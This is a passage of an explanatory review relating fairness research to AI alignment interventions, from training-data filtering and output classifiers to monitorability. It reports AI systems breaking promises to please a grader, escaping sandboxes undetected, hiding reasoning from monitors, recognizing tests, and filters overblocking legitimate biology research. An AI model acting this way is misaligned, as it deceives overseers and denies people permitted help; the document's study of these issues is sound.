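European Union law similarly distinguishes direct discrimination, which includes intentional unequal treatment, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. A company can generally justify an indirect disadvantage if it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. Hacker, Wiedemann and Zehlike (2020) argue in *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* that the company's chance of success depends heavily on what caused the disadvantage. If a hiring model disadvantages women because it learned from biased records or a badly chosen target, the employer will struggle to justify it, because it should have borne reasonable costs to avoid the problem. The employer has a better case if the disadvantage reflects a real difference relevant to the job.

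The same distinction affects which corrections the law permits. Hacker and colleagues argue that when the original procedure would have been unlawful, a company must be free to change it, including its scores. Otherwise the limits on affirmative action would force the company to keep discriminating. Cases are more difficult when the company could have justified the original gap but wants to reduce it anyway.

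For those cases, two decisions of the EU's Court of Justice treat early corrections more leniently than late ones. In *Badeck* (2000), which concerned places in training and at interviews, the court was fairly permissive about measures that take effect before anyone has ranked the candidates. It was stricter about changing a ranking afterwards in *Marschall* (1997), where it held that an employer may not automatically promote women over men and must consider each candidate's circumstances, which might include the hardship of a single father. Hacker and colleagues infer that European courts would accept pre-processing and in-processing more readily than post-processing.

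Hacker and colleagues doubt that this is a sensible place to draw the line. A company that re-ranks candidates can see exactly what it has done, whereas a change to the data or the training may overshoot and harm the other group more than anyone intended. Nagireddy and colleagues saw such overshooting when they combined corrections. Hacker and colleagues' method is mainly a form of post-processing. It moves each group's scores towards a common distribution by a fraction θ, where 0 leaves them unchanged and 1 produces demographic parity. If two groups of equal size had average scores of 0.50 and 0.32, setting θ at 0.5 would bring the averages to 0.455 and 0.365. A legislature or court could set θ for areas such as housing and education, which would make the permitted amount of correction explicit.

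European companies also need permission to hold the data. EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity and religion, though not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this exception to other systems. The article does not settle which corrections a company may make with the data.

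Hacker and colleagues propose a compromise on *Marschall* under which a company could correct a model at any stage, as long as people review the cases where individual circumstances might matter. They would not require review of every changed decision, since a large lender might change thousands. For instance, a bank could apply its thresholds without review in routine cases, and have staff review applicants who lost a loan because of the correction and had reported a particular hardship.

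## What interventions at each stage do to language models

Developers of language models can intervene at the same stages as the lenders and employers in fairness research, but few experiments compare the stages. Most test a single intervention against an uncorrected model. They also differ in what they measure, such as whether a model can supply dangerous facts, selects harmful actions, or refuses harmful requests. An intervention can improve one of these measures and leave the others unchanged.

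### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training text

A model can't repeat facts it never learned, so filtering the pretraining text could be a lasting safeguard. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from all the text. For the others, they first removed documents about biology that could help someone develop a weapon.

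Pretraining text runs to hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter had to use little computing per document. It first searched each document for a list of technical terms and passed the roughly 92% that contained few or none. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those that seemed dangerous. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. A blunter version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

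The team measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and they showed no loss of knowledge in unrelated subjects.

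The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Neither method was clearly better until the team trained the finished models further on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, over ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. Circuit breaking also failed quickly when the further training used only ordinary Wikipedia articles, which taught the filtered models nothing dangerous. The durability of filtering matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them and the developer can't recall them.

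Filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them. They answered well when given a research abstract containing the answer, while models with circuit breaking did not. Using both methods gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood further training combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtered models' ability to use supplied information could also help a company that runs its own model. The company could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and let the model search it only for trusted users.

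The team also tried to teach models false information about the dangerous topics. They found no compelling evidence that this improved on filtering, and the false information often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because it still made them familiar with the subject.

### Adding text about how AI systems behave

Filtering suits harms that depend on particular facts. It is less obvious what to remove to prevent a model from deceiving people or resisting shutdown. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) investigated in *Alignment Pretraining* whether models pick up such tendencies from writing about AI, which includes a lot of fiction and research about AI systems that turn against their makers.

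The researchers trained four more models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary text and one on text without most discussion of AI. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus invented articles, stories and lectures about AI systems in difficult situations. These invented documents made up about 1% of the total, and showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

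The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions. The team held back the other third to check whether the effect spread to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer before any post-training.

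| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the documents | Held-back situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has never read about AI systems in high-stakes situations has not learned what to avoid. The result on held-back questions shows that the model had not just memorized answers. But the same language model wrote all the questions, in the same two-choice format, so they don't show how a model would behave during a long task with real tools.

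All four models then received the same post-training on 2.15 million sample conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse replies. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The effect of pretraining therefore persisted, and post-training alone was less effective than the two together.

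This comparison is somewhat unfair to post-training. Its safety examples mostly concerned dangerous or abusive requests from users, whereas the test concerned deception and the pursuit of power. The team also didn't use reinforcement learning, which leading developers now use heavily. After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI was better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text, the opposite of what a simple theory would predict. Early training on more examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away later.

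Pretraining has lasting effects possibly because it supplies the personas available to post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a theory by Marks and colleagues in which a model learns many personas from its pretraining text, and post-training brings out and refines one of them as the assistant. On this theory, stories about trustworthy AI give post-training a better persona to start from.

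A developer can use the method without restarting pretraining. When the documents were added only in the last 1% of pretraining, the model gave misaligned answers 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. Adding them late used about a tenth as much synthetic text.

The average score on seven tests of ability fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were added throughout training, and to 47% when they were added late. Scores on some tests fell further. Adding documents throughout training cut the score on easy science questions from 85% to 74%, and adding them late cut the score on a broad test of knowledge from 53% to 47%. Each model was trained only once, so chance may explain part of these differences.

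### Harmful abilities from safe text

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Safe Data* that a model can work out harmful behaviour from safe documents, so filtering out harmful ones may not prevent it. They tested this by training small models, with 135 million parameters, on text about an imaginary medical world where they could control every fact.

In this world, drugs lead to good or bad outcomes. Li and colleagues count a document as safe if it warns that a certain drug causes heart failure, because patients need to know about side effects. They count a document as harmful if it names the same drug in answer to someone who wants to cause heart failure in another person. Both documents contain the same fact, but the first goes from the drug to the outcome and the second from the outcome to the drug.

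Models trained on data with only the harmful documents removed refused direct requests after post-training. But they gave harmful answers to 30.6% of requests when an attacker could control how the reply began, and to 43.2% after further training on harmless data. They had learned which drugs were dangerous from the warnings left in the data, and could use that knowledge to give harmful answers. Rewriting the harmful documents to describe the behaviour as dangerous led to higher rates, 43.0% and 62.0% respectively.

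Removing the warnings as well brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* was similarly strict, removing whole topics rather than only harmful instructions. The paper's models lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects, perhaps because weapons-related biology is a small part of human knowledge. In the imaginary world, bad outcomes were a large part of what there was to know. Filtering works best when a developer can remove a topic completely without removing much that people need.

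Li and colleagues instead leave the text in place and insert a short safety verdict after about every hundred words. A separate classifier writes the verdicts, and post-training uses the same format. The model learns to produce verdicts on its own writing as it goes, and to stop if a verdict is "unsafe". In the imaginary world, this cut the two rates of harmful answers to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75% accuracy on safe questions. The team then trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real educational text. The model with verdicts resisted attacks better than both an ordinary model with safety post-training and an earlier model whose developers had filtered and rewritten its pretraining text.

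Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) also found, in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, that safe text alone was not enough. As interventions, they rewrote harmful documents to explain the danger, added examples of refusals and, for some models, tagged harmful passages. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced the interventions at the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. The models saw only safe text until the interventions began.

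The best time to start the interventions depended on how the model generated its replies. With ordinary word-by-word sampling, models whose interventions started at 20% or 60% were generally the safest, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe before post-training. After harmless further training on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. The team also tested a method that generates several possible continuations at once and discards those that seem likely to be followed by the harmful-content tag. With this method, starting at the beginning worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant.

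Starting early didn't make the models less capable. Average scores on seven tests ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model that started earliest scored highest. That model also trained on the most rewritten text, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of timing and quantity. But quantity alone doesn't explain the results, because more rewritten text did not consistently make a model safer.

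The finding that safe-only text produced the least safe model does not necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because Sam and colleagues measured whether a model would go along with a harmful request, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether it knew particular facts. A model that lacks the knowledge to build a weapon can still be willing to write abusive messages, which takes no special knowledge.

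### How deep post-training goes

Most developers do their safety work in post-training, and several experiments above showed that further training can undo it. One explanation is that post-training often changes only how a reply begins. A language model writes one token at a time and bases each on everything before it. If training has made a refusal likely only in the first few tokens, a reply that doesn't open with a refusal may continue much as it would have before the safety training.

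*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this. A pretrained model tends to continue in whatever direction a text has taken. Once a sample refusal has begun "I'm sorry, but", the model already predicts the rest fairly well, so training mostly changes its predictions of the opening tokens. The paper's theorem shows that this happens at each step of two common kinds of post-training, one that uses sample answers and one that uses comparisons between answers.

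Developers can extend the effect of safety training further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary training on preferred and rejected answers with a version that presents the examples in stages. The study measured how much each method reduced the probability of the first 128 tokens in each of 200 unsafe replies. Across three models, the total reduction was about three times as large with staged training. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary training has usually faded, the average reduction was 9.0 with staged training, compared with 3.3 with ordinary training. The models trained in stages were also harder to push into harmful replies by controlling the replies' opening words.

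The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) says the evidence fits the idea that some post-training changes refusals more readily than it changes knowledge, but only for certain models and settings. Researchers have located parts of some models that produce refusals, which suggests that refusing can be fairly separate from other abilities. These findings don't show that all safety behaviour is separable in the same way, or that post-training changes only a model's style.

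Later training can also weaken a model's safety by accident. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters, and warns that post-training and distillation (training one model to imitate another) may systematically degrade safety. The three safest models all reason before answering. The models differ in many ways besides their training, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment that changes one thing at a time. Still, it suggests that developers should repeat safety tests after every round of training, including rounds meant only to improve ability.

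### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model can score highly by doing what its developers intend or by learning what graders reward. These two strategies produce different results only when the grader rewards something other than the intended behaviour.

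In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test for reward-seeking. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference rather than the leadership's.

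They applied this to early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
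|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty had come to depend on what it expected the grader to reward. It usually kept its promise when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In some cases, it recalled in its written reasoning that the leadership wanted honesty, then chose to break the promise because the grader would check only whether the code worked.

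Most of the study used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. For these, Højmark and colleagues measured sensitivity to the grader by the difference

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R_1 - \operatorname{logit} R_2, \qquad \operatorname{logit} R = \ln\frac{R}{1-R},$$

where $R_1$ is how often the model uses a style when the grader supposedly prefers it and the other authority doesn't, and $R_2$ is how often it does so when the preferences are reversed. Logits allow comparisons between common and rare behaviours. Applied to the broken promises, the formula gives about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one.

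Averaged over 14 coding tests, the difference grew during training whenever the documents set the grader against someone else. It changed much less when the documents set users against the company's leadership. The later versions are therefore unlikely to have simply become better at absorbing documents or more responsive to authority in general. The growth was clear in some tests and uncertain in others, but a second test of honesty, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern as the one about broken promises.

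Training that rewards cheating made models shift much further towards the grader's preference. For one style choice, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shifted by 33 percentage points before such training and 86 points after it. Kimi K2.5's shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

These results don't show that the released version of o3 behaves this way, since the versions tested had no safety training. The documents also made the grader's preferences unusually prominent, which may exaggerate the effect. To check the method, the team trained three models, each to please a known authority. The method generally identified the right authority, but in three of four tests it wrongly found that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

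If the finding holds more widely, more training may not fix the problem. A developer who catches a reward-seeking model lying can train it on examples in which honesty earns a high score, but Højmark and colleagues warn that the model may learn only that graders reward honesty in that kind of situation. They didn't test this, but the possibility gives developers a reason to keep safeguards that don't depend on the model's training.

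### Separate classifiers on the finished model

The most detailed results on output filters come from Anthropic, which protects its Claude models with classifiers trained on a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first published version of these classifiers, from 2025, refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs.

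That design had one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's reply. Attackers could get past both by splitting up a request or disguising a reply so that neither looked harmful by itself. Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the whole exchange. They then saved compute by having a lightweight classifier check every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity as it writes. The model has already computed this activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

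Paid testers spent many hours trying to get dangerous weapons information out of each version. An attack counts as serious in the table if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious attacks found per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
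| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and certain. The final system's security gain over the previous one is less certain. Testers found only one serious attack on the final system in about 198,000 attempts, but at the previous system's rate they would have found 1.7 on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no tester got detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. But experts outside the paid programme had managed this with the previous system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

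Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Two methods of disguise cut one Claude model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% with one method and 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive less help than an ordinary user, though other disguises might reduce accuracy less.

Even if a filter refuses only 0.05% of exchanges, most of those refusals could be mistakes. That rate means 500 refusals per million exchanges, so if only 20 per million are dangerous, at least 480 of the refused exchanges would be harmless. The cause is the low base rate, and a lender trying to detect a very rare kind of fraud would face the same difficulty.

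Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 shows how much a cautious filter can restrict legitimate use. The company deliberately set the model's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It calls these extra refusals a "safety margin". According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the filters at launch blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of questions passed on by about 85%. People could then get help with laboratory results and symptoms, but the filter still blocked professional research in areas such as virology.

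Developers can also make a filter stricter. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company made both changes within weeks and without retraining Fable 5 itself. However, users can't always tell that a filter is active. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologized and agreed to make Fable 5's safeguards covering advanced AI development visible.

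Other developers' filters vary widely. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 of them on users' requests, models' reasoning and final replies. Some, including the ShieldGemma series and LlamaGuard-2, blocked safe content much more often than they missed harmful content, and only a few balanced the two kinds of error reasonably well. Many were also vulnerable to requests written in code.

A larger or slower filter is not necessarily better. Some filters write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a 395-million-parameter classifier that gives only a verdict matched much larger reasoning filters with about a hundredth of the computation. It also caught more harmful content when very few false alarms were allowed. The study notes that existing tests may be too easy for reasoning to help. *RealGuard* (2026) keeps the reasoning inside the model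 instead of writing it out. Its 8-billion-parameter version judged a request in 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 for a filter that reasons in words, and scored 82.8 to that filter's 81.0 on a measure that accounts for both missed harm and false alarms.

A filter protects people only where it is switched on. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reported that the company's biology classifiers had not covered those chats, and that the company had revised an earlier, more favourable assessment of its own risks. Such filters also do nothing for open-weight models, where filtering the pretraining text, as in *Deep Ignorance*, has a clear advantage.

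### Group bias in language models

Language models also make the kinds of decisions that fairness researchers study, such as which job applicants to interview. A model can behave well when a question is obviously about race and badly when it isn't, a problem that fairness and alignment research share.

The best-known example comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave models short texts in either African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked what the writer was like. The models associated African American English with stereotypes more negative than any that people had expressed about African Americans in experiments. When the question openly mentioned Black people, the models' answers were much more positive.

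The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. They matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary murder trial where the only information was something the defendant had written, they chose a death sentence for about 28% of defendants who used the dialect and 23% of those who used standard English.

Post-training on human feedback improved the models' statements about Black people but did not reduce their prejudice against the dialect, probably because the feedback dealt mostly with openly racist statements. The models in the study are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The problem is still a concern, because people who rate answers can penalize only the bias they notice.

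Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared two ways to reduce bias in hiring without retraining a model. The simpler one is to add an instruction not to discriminate, which earlier studies had found could remove the bias in simple tests. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points despite such instructions, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models could also infer a candidate's group from clues such as the college they had attended, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

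The other method changes the model's internal activity while it reads an application. Karvonen and Marks used a simple set of invented examples to find the direction in which this activity differs between groups. If $h$ is the activity at some point in the model, $u$ is that direction (with length 1) and $b$ is a neutral value midway between the groups, the edited activity is

$$h' = h - (u\cdot h - b)\,u.$$

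Suppose the activity along this direction averages 3 for one group and 1 for the other. The edit sets it to 2 for everyone and leaves all other directions unchanged. This is somewhat like Feldman and colleagues' disparate impact remover, which also moves both groups to a midpoint, but the edit can be applied without knowing which group an applicant belongs to.

The edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5, while largely preserving the models' other abilities. It worked in realistic settings even though the examples used to find the direction were artificial. But it removes only the information along the chosen directions, so a developer has to know in advance which attributes to protect.

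The method also requires access to a model's internal activity. Karvonen and Marks found bias in commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but could edit only open-weight models.

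## Whether the findings on fairness carry over to alignment

A language model that shortlists job applicants can be unfair in the same way as any other hiring model, so fairness research applies to it almost directly. Most alignment work concerns other behaviour, such as deceiving a supervisor or helping someone build a weapon. Whether the fairness findings hold for such behaviour depends on how closely it resembles unfairness.

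### Unfairness as a kind of misalignment

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare instructing an AI system with writing a contract. Nobody can write a contract that covers every event. A buyer who promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas doesn't intend to pay for rotten ones, though the contract may not mention them. Developers likewise can't specify everything they want from a system. When OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

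Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call unfairness and bias in machine learning "fundamentally alignment problems". An employer wants a model to distinguish applicants by ability but not by sex or race, and has trouble expressing that goal in a form a computer can optimize. They cite papers by Hardt, Kleinberg and Zemel, among others, as attempts to solve this. The health tool that predicted costs instead of illness failed for much the same reason as the boat, because its developers had chosen a convenient stand-in for what they wanted. So the lesson of that case, to check the target before correcting anything else, applies to alignment with little change.

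In *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), Gabriel and Ghazavi describe biased algorithms as a case of "social value misalignment". They note that most technical work on alignment assumes one person instructing one system, although the results affect many people with different values. Fairness researchers have had to deal with disagreements over values for longer, since their measures conflict and each has its supporters. In *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (2020), Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung draw on fairness research to argue that developers should assess the whole system of people and software in which a model operates, as Fazelpour and Lipton also recommend.

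In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses fairness research to argue that alignment has no single correct target. In one well-known project, researchers removed sexist associations from a computer's representations of words. They broke the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", which required judging which associations were stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning.

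Großmann's other example from fairness research is predictive policing. Suppose two districts have the same crime rate, but a model sends more police to the one with more recorded crime. The police then record more crime there, and the model sends even more police. Research that Großmann cites found that this loop can run out of control even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. AI systems could have a similar effect on people's values by gradually changing the preferences people use to judge those systems.

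Großmann argues that training, monitoring and formal verification all leave serious failures possible, but does not compare the stages of correction. The paper acknowledges that many of the proofs behind this argument concern the worst case. Developers can often reduce a risk they can't eliminate. Despite the impossibility theorems in fairness, the agencies in Los Angeles and Oregon narrowed the gaps they cared about most.

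### Failures that are hard to count

A bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid, so it can count its mistakes. Some alignment problems are similar. Experts can label a set of requests as dangerous or harmless, and a developer can count how many dangerous ones a filter misses. Much of the practical advice from fairness research applies to these problems. For instance, developers should set a filter's threshold, like a bank's, using cases that weren't in its training data.

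Other failures are too rare to count this way. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each task, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$, a developer needs enough tests without a failure that

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

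Checking for a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 tests, but checking for a rate of one in a million takes about three million. Großmann points out that even very rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. At 100 million tasks a day, a rate of one in a million would still mean about 100 daily failures. A few extra mistakes hardly affect fairness measures, because these compare averages between groups, but a single alignment failure could be catastrophic.

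The labels can also be wrong, as they were in the résumé experiment. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and raters can reward an answer that only looks good. Großmann cites an experiment in which a model was trained harder and harder to score well with an imperfect grader. Judged by a better standard, its answers first improved and then got worse.

The warning about biased labels carries over to alignment, but Blum and Stangl's remedy, a fairness constraint, mostly doesn't. It relies on knowing that both groups are equally good at the job, a fact the biased ratings hide. Developers of language models rarely have such a fact about the mistakes their raters make.

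Großmann also warns against calling a system misaligned just because it caused harm, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one can be harmless for a long time. Developers should therefore specify what they want before they see the results, just as courts judge negligence by what people could have known at the time. A bank has the same reason to pick a fairness measure before checking which one its model passes.

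### Whether a finished model reveals enough

In fairness research, a late correction works well only if the model's output contains the necessary information. In the counterexample from Woodworth and colleagues, correcting the full scores therefore worked, but correcting the yes-or-no decisions did not.

A system that checks a language model needs similar information. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Monitors often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working on a task, because a plan may appear there before the model acts on it. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues used goes further and reads the model's internal activity. Like a bank that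 keeps the full scores, it can use information that the final output may not contain.

The relevant information is becoming harder to get. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. When a model can do more reasoning without writing it out, a monitor has less to read. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

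AISI also tested whether models could escape a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do. The monitor had access only to the models' actions, not their reasoning. In the weakest of the simulated sandboxes, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning or is hard to disguise.

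Developers can influence how easy their models are to monitor. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that most models were fairly monitorable and that longer chains of thought generally made monitoring easier. A developer could replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model would be about as capable and easier to monitor, but would use more computing power. In fairness research, Globus-Harris and colleagues also changed the training so that the information needed for a later correction would be available. This idea carries over well to alignment, although the OpenAI paper's other main finding, that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, may not hold for the newest models.

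Adversarial debiasing carries over less well. It trains a predictor to hide people's group from an adversary, which achieves the goal in fairness. Suppose a developer similarly trained a language model until a monitor found no sign of misbehaviour in its chain of thought. The model might have stopped misbehaving, but it might only have stopped writing about it, which would make the problem harder to find. According to research that Großmann cites, training against such monitors can encourage this concealment.

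### Two possible decisions, or countless replies

A bank's model makes one of two decisions about each applicant, so correcting the output can turn any refusal into an approval. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could write $10^{500}$ different replies of 100 tokens. A filter can block a bad reply or trigger another attempt, but it can't supply a good answer if the model can't produce one.

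The filter's own decision is still a simple yes or no, so much of the theory of post-processing applies to it. Let $q$ be the probability that an exchange is dangerous, given everything the filter can see. If allowing a dangerous exchange costs $c_d$ and blocking a harmless one costs $c_h$, the filter should block whenever

$$q > \frac{c_h}{c_h + c_d}.$$

If a missed danger is 999 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is 0.001, so the filter should block some exchanges that are almost 99.9% likely to be harmless. This helps explain why a developer might accept many mistaken refusals. As in lending, how well the rule works depends on how accurate the estimates of $q$ are.

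Fairness measures can also conflict when applied to filters that block dangerous questions. Suppose one in 1,000 virology questions is dangerous, but only one in 100,000 questions about general medicine. In both fields, the filter catches 90% of dangerous questions, and half the questions it blocks are dangerous. By Chouldechova's formula, it will wrongly block about 900 of every million harmless virology questions but only nine of every million harmless medical ones. Virologists will therefore face far more wrongful blocks, even though a blocked question is equally likely to be dangerous in both fields. If the developer equalizes the rates of wrongful blocking instead, the filter must miss more dangerous virology questions, or its blocks must become less reliable in medicine, unless the filter itself improves.

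Blocking replies one at a time can fail even if every decision looks right. Großmann cites research in which individually safe answers revealed harmful information when combined. A filter that reads a whole conversation could catch this, but not if someone spread the questions over several accounts. Großmann also describes theoretical work by Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter could distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones, and identified settings in which filtering outputs is computationally intractable. These results show that no efficient filter can work for every possible model, but the filters that Cunningham and colleagues tested withstood nearly all the attacks on them.

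Some goals concern more than individual replies. Gabriel and Ghazavi point out that compassion is a disposition, which depends on what a system would do in many different circumstances. A filter might block cruel replies without making the model compassionate. A developer who wants a particular disposition probably has to change the training or the data, as Tice and colleagues did when they added stories about well-behaved AI systems.

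Cruz and Hardt's finding that adjusting thresholds matched or beat other fairness methods is therefore weak evidence about alignment. It probably applies when a language model scores applicants or sorts requests into a few categories, provided the scores are accurate. No comparable experiment exists for open-ended replies. The experiments by O'Brien, Tice, Cunningham and their colleagues each covered only one or two stages, so none compared corrections to the data, training and outputs at the same level of safety, as Cruz and Hardt did at the same level of fairness.

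Such a comparison would also need a measure of each correction's drawbacks. In fairness research, the drawback is usually extra mistakes. A corrected language model can lose accuracy, refuse harmless requests or use more computing power, and there is no natural way to weigh these against each other. One developer might reject a change to the pretraining data that lowered average test scores by 4 points, while another might consider the loss trivial. Rodolfa and colleagues found that making public programmes fairer caused almost no loss of accuracy, but that finding does not help here because those programmes could swap one borderline case for another within a fixed number of places.

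### Models that recognize a test

A loan model gives the same score to the same file whether an auditor or a bank clerk submits it. A language model might behave differently when tested, because test questions often look different from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien et al.) describes how a model that recognizes a test could use this to appear safer, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities or by acting more cooperatively than it would in normal use.

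Recent models often show signs of recognizing tests. 凤凰网 reported that in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and neither considering nor believing it shows that the model behaved differently as a result.

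In its own audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for that effect more directly. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge model then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test seemed to have affected a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But the company gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and without that information nobody can correct the test results for it.

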